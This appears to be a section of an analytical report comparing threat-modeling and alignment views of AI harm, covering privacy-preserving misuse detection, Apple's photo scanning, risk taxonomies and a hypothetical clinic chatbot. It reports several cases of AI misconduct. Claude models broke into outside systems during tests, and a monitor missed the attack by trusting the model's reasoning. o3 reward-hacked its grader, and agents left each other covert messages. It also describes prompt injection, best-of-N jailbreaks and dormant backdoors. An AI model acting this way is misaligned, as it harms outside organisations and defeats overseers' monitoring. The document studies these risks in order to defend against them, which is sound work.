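*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 essay that draws on Yudkowsky and Christiano, compares a badly built AI to a badly built bridge. The bridge falls down, but the AI could be like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring itself down. The essay quotes Christiano on how such an AI might arise. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wants influence will also score well, because good scores are a way to gain it.

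On this view, watching the AI more closely isn't enough. If prison guards start watching one office, prisoners who were planning a tunnel there can dig in the next one. Fixing each flaw as it appears doesn't work either if the first serious flaw lets the adversary in.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects that a training process does not plot against its designers. A burglar studies a lock because he wants to get in, but training only adjusts a model's numbers to improve its score, and it doesn't save up a designer's mistakes to use later. If that's right, training a model is more like dealing with metal fatigue than guarding against a burglar, and engineers can learn a good deal from ordinary testing.

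Yudkowsky's side can answer that the danger is in what training produces, and Pope can fairly ask for evidence that it produces models that plot. But training can also exploit a mistake without any plotting. If a grader accepts answers that only look correct, training will favor a model that produces them. The late version of o3 had apparently learned to put what its grader would accept ahead of what its developer wanted.

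One reply to the essay takes a middle position, arguing that security is so difficult that designers should try to avoid creating an adversary, for example by catching dangerous tendencies early. Whatever detects these tendencies would have to be extremely reliable, but no intelligent adversary would be working against it yet. The approach assumes that AI improves gradually. Another reply explains that Yudkowsky doubts that such an adversary will be easy to avoid, and wants a design that stays safe even if the AI turns out far more capable than its makers intended.

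The Claude incidents support Pope's view on plotting, because a model that asks eight times to quit, or usually stops when someone repeats the rules, is not acting like an infiltrator. OpenAI's July incident is closer to what Yudkowsky fears, because agents that were supposed to be separate left each other messages through a shared internal service. Even then, the agents were working on a test OpenAI had given them.

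Pope's objection doesn't make adversarial design unnecessary. Anthropic later ran a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript to see whether it would have caught the attack. The monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and it missed the attack because it judged from that reasoning that the internet was simulated. There is no evidence that Mythos 5 wrote the reasoning to deceive anyone, but an engineer who had planned for a lying model would also have checked the network connection.

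## Checking private conversations for misuse

Anthropic could study the break-ins in its tests because it kept the transcripts. When a bank or a hospital uses the same models, the transcripts may contain account details or patient records, and the customer may not want Anthropic to have a copy.

A developer that wants to catch malicious users has to read what people type, or have software read it. A privacy engineer who counts the developer among the adversaries wants to make that impossible. Recent cases support both positions. Monitoring activity let Anthropic find the spies who used Claude Code, while thieves stole prompts from Together AI that they couldn't have taken if the company hadn't stored them.

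In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system meant to detect misuse while keeping conversations private. Software looks for misuse across many conversations, and the company's own employees normally can't read them.

### Attacks spread over many conversations

Many business customers had zero data retention, so the provider's software checked each request separately and kept nothing afterward. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on what such a check can miss. In her example, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An honest IT worker might ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in.

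Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single version may look merely odd, but software that checks all of them together will detect the repetition.

Better training can't fully replace this kind of monitoring, because even a model with good values judges only the current conversation. Alignment researchers also have reason to want records, because some risks that develop over time involve no malicious user. OpenAI's examples include an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, which is a possible sign of misalignment.

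From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required conversations with its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to be stored for 30 days, even for businesses that had previously had zero retention. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. If software flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted each conversation after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

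In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule. Some large companies, including Nvidia, reportedly did restrict their use of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why regulated industries found the rule difficult. Laws and professional rules limit who can see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to. A firm that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and rewrite its contracts.

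### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Suppose a thief has stolen a bank employee's login and uses it to ask Houze's two questions, one on Monday and one on Thursday. With Private Safety Processing, this is roughly what happens:

1. OpenAI's existing software checks Monday's question by itself and finds nothing wrong, so the model answers it.
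2. The question and answer go into storage that the bank controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that the bank controls.
3. On Thursday, automated software looks at the two conversations together and detects a possible attack.
4. The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high."
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own records, and can choose to show OpenAI the conversations if it wants to appeal or help.

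The software in the third step has to read the text to compare it, so the promise is about what OpenAI's employees can see. One way to support that promise is to run the software in a trusted execution environment, where the customer can check which program is handling the data. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, recommends this sort of technology in the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* and rejects the idea that safety requires broad access to users' data. Tetali also lists problems such designs still face, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

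In its developer documentation from November, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It may then store their conversations in encrypted logs that no employee reads unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity," it may also let employees read the conversations its software flags. Whatever the customer's settings, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because it has a legal duty to report them.

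These exceptions are reasonable, but customers have to trust OpenAI to use them sparingly. The written notice that someone may read its material lets a bank stop sending anything sensitive, but it also lets an attacker do the same.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, after working on it with more than 100 customers, including members of a group of bank security chiefs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the group's head, Scott DePasquale, on the questions they had to settle: "who holds the data, who holds the keys," what the automated review can see, and when a person may look.

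If the thief uses the bank's Claude account instead, both conversations go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins. It sends a flag directly to the bank's security team, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversations. The team reads them, finds out that the employee was on vacation that week, and cancels the login.

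Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes how such a key works for data that Anthropic itself stores. The customer creates the key with its cloud company, lets Anthropic use it, and can revoke that access. The customer's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with the key. A bank could therefore see from its log how often Anthropic's systems had used the key, but not what they did with the text after decrypting it.

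The table compares the two systems with the rule customers disliked. Under Anthropic's new system, customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. The last column assumes they choose all three.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI | The customer |
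| Who controls the keys | The provider, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who receives a flag | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer |
| Who reads the flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

In August, before Anthropic's announcement, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep the alert. A month later, Anthropic was also offering to let the customer keep the case records.

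Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the fall, and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. In the August risk report, Anthropic had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests. Going without retention for a few months may be a sensible risk with well-known banks, but it weakens the case that the original rule had to apply to them.

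### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the flag to the bank works well because the bank is the victim. The Storm-2139 group also used other companies' logins, and those companies would presumably have wanted to know.

If spies open an account through a front company, they receive the flag themselves. They learn that they've been detected and which conversations gave them away, so they can try a different approach. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would at least know the category and severity, and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement says that the customer's staff take over once they have the flag. It doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic, or what happens if the customer ignores the flag.

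Both companies offer their systems only to eligible customers, which should keep out many front companies. But the group that misused Claude in 2025 claimed to work for cybersecurity firms. Such a firm is a plausible business customer and has a good excuse for asking about break-ins.

Dividing the evidence among customers also makes some attacks harder to investigate. If a thief uses stolen logins at five companies, each company has only its own share of the evidence. OpenAI might notice that five customers had the same category of alert in one week, but it couldn't read the conversations to check whether one person had written them all. Gogia said that zero retention has only moved the work of investigating.

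### One right flag in a hundred

Most flags will probably be wrong, even if the software is very good, because abuse is rare. Write b for the share of conversations that are abusive, d for the share of those that the software detects, and f for the share of innocent conversations that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is abusive, and the software flags 99 percent of abusive conversations and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. (OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements don't include actual rates.) In ten million conversations, 100 are abusive, and the software catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one in 100 flagged conversations is abusive.

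Someone then has to read about 100 innocent conversations for each abusive one, or the provider has to act without reviewing the flags and punish mostly innocent people. Catching the last 1 percent of abuse would barely change that ratio. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

The new systems leave most of this reading to the customer. A bank whose staff have 200,000 conversations a day would get about 200 flags a day, two of them correct, and would need a team to deal with them. A law firm with 1,000 conversations a day would get about one flag a day but a correct one only about every three months, by which time whoever reads the flags may have stopped taking them seriously.

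OpenAI has the opposite problem, because it can suspend a customer but can't see the text. At these rates, nearly everyone it acted against on the signal alone would be innocent. A customer could clear its name by sharing the conversation, but it would give up the privacy the system promised. Guilty customers have less reason to appeal, so most of those who showed OpenAI their conversations would be innocent.

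Looking at many conversations together can reduce false alarms. Suppose the software raises an alert only after three flags on one account. An innocent person with 100 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one false flag, but only about a one in 6,600 chance of getting three or more. An attacker with ten abusive conversations will almost certainly get at least three.

That calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but they often aren't. A toxicologist asks about poisons every week, and a security tester asks about break-ins every day, so both will exceed almost any threshold. A threshold also works only if each abusive conversation looks suspicious by itself. Neither of Houze's two questions does, and to connect them the software has to store information about Monday's conversation until Thursday.

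### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

Apple planned to use a threshold of this kind in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. Security researchers call this *client-side scanning* because the check happens on the user's device (the client), not on a company's server.

For each photo, the phone would compute a fingerprint designed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly altered the picture. It would compare this with a list of fingerprints from child-protection organizations, hiding both the list and the result from the phone's owner. After about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt the matching pictures. An employee would review them, and Apple would report genuine cases. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

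That October, Troncoso and 13 other security researchers criticized the idea in a paper. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that a scanner on every phone is a new attack surface, which governments, criminals and even a user's partner could try to exploit. Offenders could study the copy on their own phones and learn to alter pictures so that they no longer matched. Someone who wanted to cause trouble could make harmless-looking pictures that did match and send them to a victim. This was plausible, because within two weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted an early version of the fingerprint software and produced two different images with the same fingerprint.

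Abelson and colleagues' other main argument is that a government could misuse the list of banned images. The scanner only compares fingerprints, so it works just as well on a cartoon of a president as on a picture of child abuse. A government could order Apple to add the cartoon to the list, and the phone's owner, who can't read the list, wouldn't know.

Apple answered that it would refuse such orders and use only fingerprints supplied by at least two organizations in different countries. It could also point out that other companies already scanned photos on their servers, while under its own design employees would see nothing until an account had many matches. These are fair points, and requiring a second organization would have stopped one government from secretly adding a cartoon alone. But relying on Apple to keep its promise is a trust assumption, and two allied governments could have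 supplied the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and canceled it in December 2022.

### What carries over to AI services

The argument about the list also applies to AI services, but their software looks for kinds of behavior instead of particular pictures, so adding a target means adding a category. Software that can recognize someone planning a cyberattack could probably learn to recognize someone planning a protest or a journalist discussing a source. An update could add the new category without changing anything the user sees, which is one reason software updates are a hard problem for these designs.

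OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems send flags to the customer, a protection that Apple's lacked. If a bank began to get alerts about employees who criticized the government, it would know that the software had a new target. This protection wouldn't help if the provider built a category whose flags went only to the provider. An outsider would have to inspect the software to rule that out, but publishing it in full would also show attackers what to avoid.

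False matches also remain a problem. If an assistant reads an employee's incoming mail and a stranger's email contains questions about growing a dangerous virus, the software might flag the employee, who never asked them. Customers who investigate flags themselves can see where the text came from, but OpenAI can't, because it receives only the category and severity.

If each customer stores its own conversations, a thief would have to break into many companies to steal what a single provider once held. However, the checking software still needs access to all the conversations, so anyone who took control of it might be able to read them, at least until customers noticed the strange activity and withdrew their keys.

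The comparison is weakest on how much privacy the scanner takes away. A phone holds photos and notes that its owner may never mean to share, and Apple's plan would have put a scanner on the phone itself. A chatbot's provider usually has to process prompts in readable form anyway, so a scanner exposes much less new information. That difference shrinks if providers move their models into sealed hardware, which Miller reports OpenAI was testing in November. The scanner could then become the main way for information about a conversation to leave the sealed machine, and the loss of privacy would depend on what the scanner was looking for.

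### Employees and individual users

Both systems protect the customer, which is a company. Suppose an employee at the bank asks a chatbot how to report her manager for fraud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees can't read her question, but her employer stores a copy and controls the encryption keys. If the software flags her question by mistake, the flag also goes to her employer. Under ordinary zero retention, the provider's rules didn't require anyone to keep a copy, although the bank could already record her chats. A rule about who inside the bank may open the logs would protect her more than the encryption does.

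Neither system covers personal accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI's excludes the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic was already retaining conversations from its consumer plans before the June rule.

Both systems would be difficult to extend to individuals because they depend on an organization between the user and the provider that can investigate. A person who uses a chatbot alone has no such organization. If the software sent the flag to the user, it would warn an attacker and do little for a teenager in Adam Raine's situation, who needs someone else to notice. If it sent the flag to the provider, an employee would have to read the conversation or act without reading it. An independent reviewer could read it instead, but users would then have to trust the reviewer with the same private text.

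## The ten cases compared

In the table, "threat model" means the description a security or privacy engineer would give, and "alignment" means asking what the model was trying to do and for whom.

| Case | Who was harmed | Who or what caused it | Did the model do what its principal wanted? | What each description shows | Remedy each suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road tolls | Drivers, whose routes the toll company could record | The company's record, open to misuse by staff, thieves or courts | Yes (ordinary software, no AI model) | Threat model: the company doesn't need the routes. Alignment: nothing wrong, since the bill is right | Threat model: calculate the bill in the car. Alignment: none |
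| Chatbot prompts | Customers whose prompts other people copied | Thieves, resellers and providers | Nothing suggests otherwise | Threat model: every company on the route can read the prompt. Alignment: nothing wrong | Threat model: sealed hardware, encryption or a local model. Alignment: none |
| Training data | People whose words or details a model repeats | The person who extracts them, and the developer that trained on them | The user, yes; the developer, no | Threat model: strangers can get text out of the weights. Alignment: an unintended behavior | Threat model: differential privacy. Alignment: train the model not to repeat personal details |
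| Inferred facts | People who post under pseudonyms | Anyone willing to spend a few dollars on profiling them | Usually | Threat model: cheap profiling exposes old posts. Alignment: a helpful answer that harms a third party | Threat model: rewrite text before publishing it. Alignment: teach the model who should learn what |
| Email assistant | Potentially the employee and her employer | An outsider's email | No | Threat model: a stranger can use the assistant's access. Alignment: the model obeys someone who isn't its principal | Threat model: close the routes out. Alignment: train the model to rank instructions |
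| Circumvented safeguards | The organizations the spies attacked; Adam Raine | Spies who lied to Claude; in Adam's case, disputed | The spies, mostly; Anthropic, no; in Adam's case, disputed | Threat model: users can lie, and a user can be the person at risk. Alignment: a deceived model, and perhaps one too eager to please | Threat model: check identities and respond to flags. Alignment: train for the user's lasting good |
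| Image tools | Women and girls in photographs | Users, and the companies offering the tools | The user, yes; xAI, disputed | Threat model: the person pictured needs protection from both user and operator. Alignment: obedience can harm a third party | Threat model: verify consent or block such edits. Alignment: train the model to refuse |
| Pentagon dispute | Anthropic, shut out of defense work; otherwise, harms that each side fears | A customer or a developer that the other side distrusts | Mostly, though Claude refused some requests | Threat model: each side is the other's adversary. Alignment: a faithful model also serves a bad principal | Threat model: test each version and keep a second supplier. Alignment: refusals that apply to every principal |
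| Break-ins during tests | Outside organizations | Claude models, and testers who left a connection open | No | Threat model: an open route to the internet. Alignment: biased reasoning and recklessness | Threat model: cut the connection. Alignment: give the model an accepted way to quit |
| Misuse checks | Users whose chats someone reads, or victims of misuse that nobody notices | Malicious users, and providers or employers with access | Often | Threat model: whoever does the checking can also read the chats. Alignment: the model judges one conversation at a time | Threat model: customers hold the data and keys. Alignment: better refusals, which can't connect separate chats |

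### Patterns in the table

The model clearly failed its principals in only two rows, the email assistant and the break-ins during tests. In most of the others, it served at least one principal, but someone was still harmed or at risk. Aligning the model more closely with its user's intent would have left most of those harms unchanged or made them worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a similar problem with far more capable AI. They think preventing catastrophic misuse will also require robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, especially, good governance.

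In five rows (training data, inferred facts, the spying campaign, image tools and the break-ins), all or many of the victims were third parties. Under either description, they are protected only if a principal, or whoever writes the threat model, chooses to protect them.

Eight rows list a company that built, ran or tested the system as a possible cause, though some of these are only allegations. That company usually also has to install the remedy. Running a local model and rewriting one's own posts are among the few remedies that people can adopt by themselves.

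The two descriptions miss different things. Alignment is little help with tolls and stolen prompts, where the harm depends on who holds the data. A list of human attackers would have missed the break-ins and described Adam badly. The remedies also differ. An engineer limits what people and programs can reach, while an alignment researcher tries to change what the model does with the access it has. If one remedy fails, the other may still work. The ten cases aren't a random sample, so these counts don't show how common each kind of harm is.

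### Threat modeling inside a safety assessment

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have confused alignment with safety. In engineering, a *system requirement* describes what a system must do to satisfy the people it serves, and value alignment is one such requirement. Safety means the system doesn't harm people or its surroundings, even when it works as its makers intended.

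A self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. Because it could always do so and still cause crashes, a separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing into a lane if that would force another driver, traveling at a legal speed, to brake or swerve sharply.

Khlaaf, like Qi and colleagues, uses "safety" for protecting the surroundings from the system and "security" for protecting the system from its surroundings. She would therefore start with a safety assessment and use threat modeling as one part of it. The assessment lists attacks and other *hazards*, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rates each by probability and severity.

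This kind of assessment works well for the image tools. A tool that makes a fake nude image of a colleague on request has met its requirement, but the assessment would still record the harm to her. It also works for the break-ins, because a test machine that can reach the internet is a hazard even if nobody plans an attack.

For the email assistant, the assessor needs a threat model to work out the probability of harm. A malicious email that rarely works becomes a large risk if the attacker sends thousands instead of one, so the assessor must estimate how many to expect.

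Road tolls fit less well. A toll company with honest managers and good security might get a low risk score, and an assessor might then let it keep everyone's routes. PrETP keeps the routes in the car, so no assessor has to make that judgment. It is also meant to protect drivers from the system's own operator, which is hard to describe as protecting a system from its surroundings. Khlaaf does recognize privacy as an area where safety and security overlap, and concedes that nobody yet has good methods for estimating how likely an AI system is to fail.

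### Dividing harm by intent

Lin and colleagues assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security, so misuse can fall under either. They call it a safety problem when a patient relies on false medical advice that a chatbot gave in ordinary use, and a security problem when an attacker uses prompt injection to make a chatbot write malicious code.

They also describe how a safety problem can lead to a security problem. A model that trusts text too readily has a safety flaw, which an attacker can exploit to steal data. Fixing the flaw may then create a new weakness, and the cycle repeats. Like Qi and colleagues, they want developers to manage safety and security together.

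The email assistant fits this account well. The break-ins are harder to classify because they were accidents for Anthropic but intrusions for the victims. Using only one label would obscure one of the two remedies, which were better isolation for the tests and better passwords for the victims.

Harm from image tools fits neither category well. A man who uses one to undress a colleague in a photo may intend to humiliate her, in which case the harm isn't an accident. But Lin and colleagues define security as resilience to attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations, and many Grok users apparently got such images just by asking for them. The tool was working normally, and the person attacked was the woman in the picture.

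Knowing whether someone intends harm helps in choosing a defense, as with the checksum and the secret key, but it helps much less in deciding whom to protect. The woman in the picture needs protection whether the user is malicious or thinks he is making a joke.

### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harms that would significantly damage humanity. It groups risks by the kind of defense each needs.

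| Risk area | What happens | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | The world is complicated |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person or system wouldn't have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

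The plan focuses mainly on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing to make very severe mistakes unlikely, and they think structural risks often require new norms or institutions that one developer can't create.

Developers use both approaches to address misalignment. They first try to train an aligned model. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

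The spying campaign is clearly misuse. The break-ins could be misalignment or mistakes, depending on what Claude knew. Shah and colleagues define knowing very broadly, and include cases where training has led a model to sincerely believe that a harmful act is good. Mythos 5 convinced itself that real systems were part of an exercise, which is probably closer to misalignment than to an ordinary mistake.

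The image tools show that the table has no category for harm the developer accepts. If xAI deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards, as Virginia and Oregon allege, and accepted that the result would be sexualized images of real people, those images weren't against the developer's intent, so they were neither misuse nor misalignment. They weren't a structural risk either, since better safeguards on Grok could have prevented them. The Pentagon's fear of Anthropic doesn't fit the table either, because the table defines misuse and misalignment by what the developer wants.

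This is a reasonable limit for a developer planning how to control its own models. Shah and colleagues also say the four areas overlap and don't cover everything, and most of the ten cases are far less severe than the harms they have in mind. But a regulator who adopted the list would need a fifth area for harm that the developer intends or accepts.

### When misuse and misalignment look alike

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. When AI is a tool, it matters whether a person is using it. But once AI systems act for themselves, a person can misuse one by giving it a goal and leaving it to work, and its behavior may then look just like that of a system that chose the same goal itself.

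The defenses also overlap. A developer can use similar software to monitor users and to monitor models. Looking for a model that secretly plans to change its behavior is much like looking for one that an attacker has programmed to change in response to a particular phrase. An AI that sends another AI a hidden, harmful message poses much the same problem as a person who writes a jailbreak.

The spying campaign and the break-ins partly support Ngo. An administrator who finds an intruder in a database needs to shut it out, whether it is working for a spy or searching for a flag in a test. But the developer needs to know how the intrusion began to choose a remedy. Banning accounts helped against the spies but wouldn't have prevented the break-ins during tests. Letting a model quit a broken task would help with those, but wouldn't stop a spy who gives it a task it can finish.

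Ngo suggests thinking instead about *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. This idea suits the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which outsiders may not be able to tell whether a general or his AI is in charge. It doesn't help with most of the cases in the table, such as the man who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a colleague or ChatGPT printing strangers' phone numbers, because they don't involve an attempt to seize power.

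He does give a good reason to ask how powerful the people involved are. Publishing a model's weights looks risky if terrorists are the main danger from biological weapons, but if the danger is a government that will have powerful AI anyway, open models might do more to help its potential victims defend themselves.

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already questioned these categories. She thought a likely disaster was AI giving some people what they want at the expense of things they don't own or care about. Several of the ten cases are smaller versions of this. A manager who links an employee's pseudonymous accounts may only be curious, and the model has no goal of harming her, but she still loses her privacy.

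### Misalignment as an insider threat

Security engineers already know how to guard against employees who misuse their access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* extends this idea to misaligned models, which it calls "agentic insider threats" and which need no outside attacker to cause harm. It compares them to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the company's goals.

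The survey describes two forms of the problem. An agent can *drift*, changing a little with each session until its behavior is noticeably different. Monitoring over many sessions may reveal this. Harmful behavior can also lie *dormant* in the weights until something triggers it. The logs would show nothing unusual before then, so engineers would have to look for it inside the model.

Security researchers disagree about whether to count the model as an adversary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself." *AI Security Priorities* calls for tests that include agents as the source of the threat. A team using the narrower definition might treat the break-ins as someone else's responsibility, even though it knows how to close the network connection that allowed them.

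The break-ins only partly fit the insider description. The survey's insider behaves well in tests and goes wrong after release, but the Claude models went wrong during the tests. The survey also claims that no test before release can detect an insider threat, which follows from its definition of an insider as something that passes those tests. Anthropic's replays show that testers can still learn when a reckless model is likely to cause harm. A reckless insider can also do damage, so putting the model on the list doesn't require settling the dispute between Yudkowsky and Pope over whether training produces models that plot.

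### Whom "security" protects

Some AI security researchers worry that "security" in the large labs increasingly means protecting the developer, especially from foreign governments that want to steal its models, rather than protecting the people who use its systems. A lab could guard its weights very well while its customers' email assistants still followed instructions from strangers.

The forum post *how do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* reports that cybersecurity professionals gave its author several definitions of AI security. Some meant protecting leading labs from espionage or sabotage, some meant securing the AI that ordinary companies use, and others meant using AI to attack or defend computers.

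*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) makes a related criticism of the safety frameworks in which developers set limits for their own models. A security rule only has to satisfy whoever wrote it, while safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate, so a developer can obey its own rules and still leave other people in danger. Singhal therefore thinks the frameworks are closer to security than to safety, even though they can reduce real risks.

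In *Why Security Comes First*, Brundage argues for protecting the labs. Developers will probably do too little to prevent theft of their technology unless governments or the public press them, because they don't suffer all the harm from a theft and strong security may slow them down. If a model has been stolen, outsiders may not know whose safety practices to check.

This is a good argument, because a thief could remove a model's refusals and run it without anyone monitoring the conversations. Guarding the weights would protect the public too. But none of the ten cases involved stolen weights, so guarding the weights alone would not have prevented any of them.

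### A combined assessment of a health-advice chatbot

The following assessment asks five questions that draw on both approaches. The combination is this report's own synthesis, not a published or tested method.

A hypothetical chain of clinics has a chatbot that answers patients' questions, reads medical websites and books appointments. One company developed the model and another hosts it. A 58-year-old woman asks about pain after meals. The chatbot tells her to take an antacid and wait a week, but she needs to see a doctor that day.

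The assessment should start with who is protected, putting patients before the clinics' reputation and the developer's property. It should also cover people who never use the chatbot, such as a son whose mother asks about his drug problem.

The clinics also have to decide which patients and complaints the chatbot is for. Khlaaf calls a description of the conditions a system is designed to handle its *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm, and a chatbot that gives good advice about colds may give bad advice about pregnancy, so each use needs its own assessment. Khlaaf also lists characteristics such as age, disability and language, which would prompt the clinics to check whether the chatbot serves some patients worse than others.

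The second question is who or what could harm these people. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns against assuming that every party, including the developer and the operator, is honest. Here the possible sources of harm include clinic managers who want fewer appointments, curious staff at the hosting company, a partner who picks up the patient's phone, companies that sell remedies online, and the model itself.

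The third question is what route the harm takes, and the fourth is whose intent the model serves. The same bad advice could have at least four explanations.

| Route to the bad advice | Whose intent the model served | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't know that the pain could be serious | The patient's, but it made a mistake | Better medical training, and a rule that sends certain symptoms to a nurse |
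| Training rewarded answers that patients liked, and patients like reassurance | Nobody's, since it was seeking approval | Reward accurate advice instead |
| The clinics told it to reduce same-day appointments | The clinics', against the patient's | Forbid such instructions, and train the model to refuse them |
| An antacid seller hid instructions in a web page | A stranger's | Restrict which sites it reads and what their text can change |

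Testers can often tell these causes apart by repeating the question with one thing removed. If the advice improves without the web page or without the clinics' instructions, whatever they removed was probably the cause. If neither change helps, testers can ask the model directly what such a pain might mean. If the model describes the danger when asked directly but still reassures the patient, it has probably learned to please people.

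The route also affects how many patients are at risk. Suppose 20 patients each ask one urgent question a month, and the model's ordinary mistakes affect 5 percent of them, or one patient. If the seller's page appears in a tenth of the urgent searches and always misleads the model, it affects two patients. Ordinary mistakes affect an average of 0.9 of the other 18, which brings the total to 2.9. If the seller gets the page into every urgent search, all 20 patients are affected. Ordinary testing can estimate the 5 percent, but the clinics need a threat model to judge how many searches the page could reach.

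Harm can also occur when the advice is right. If the hosting company stores the conversation, an employee may learn about the woman's illness. A design that keeps the text off the company's disks would help protect her from that, but a better answer wouldn't.

The last question is who is responsible when the chatbot fails. The clinics should be responsible for their instructions and for having a nurse available, the developer for what it trained the model to do, and the hosting company for any data it keeps. They should agree on this before the first patient uses the chatbot. According to the survey, when an agent causes harm after 30 steps of reasoning and 12 uses of tools, no single party is obviously responsible. The survey also cites a test in which every system for recording agents' actions lost at least 30 percent of the evidence about what caused what. Singhal wants incident reports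 to identify who made the decisions as well as what the model did. For this chatbot, that means recording the clinics' instructions, the web pages it read and the model version.

However, a record detailed enough to explain the bad advice also contains the patient's private questions. The clinics could keep it with her medical file, which they already have to protect, and require the hosting company to keep no copy. They would still need to limit which of their staff can open it and tell patients it exists.
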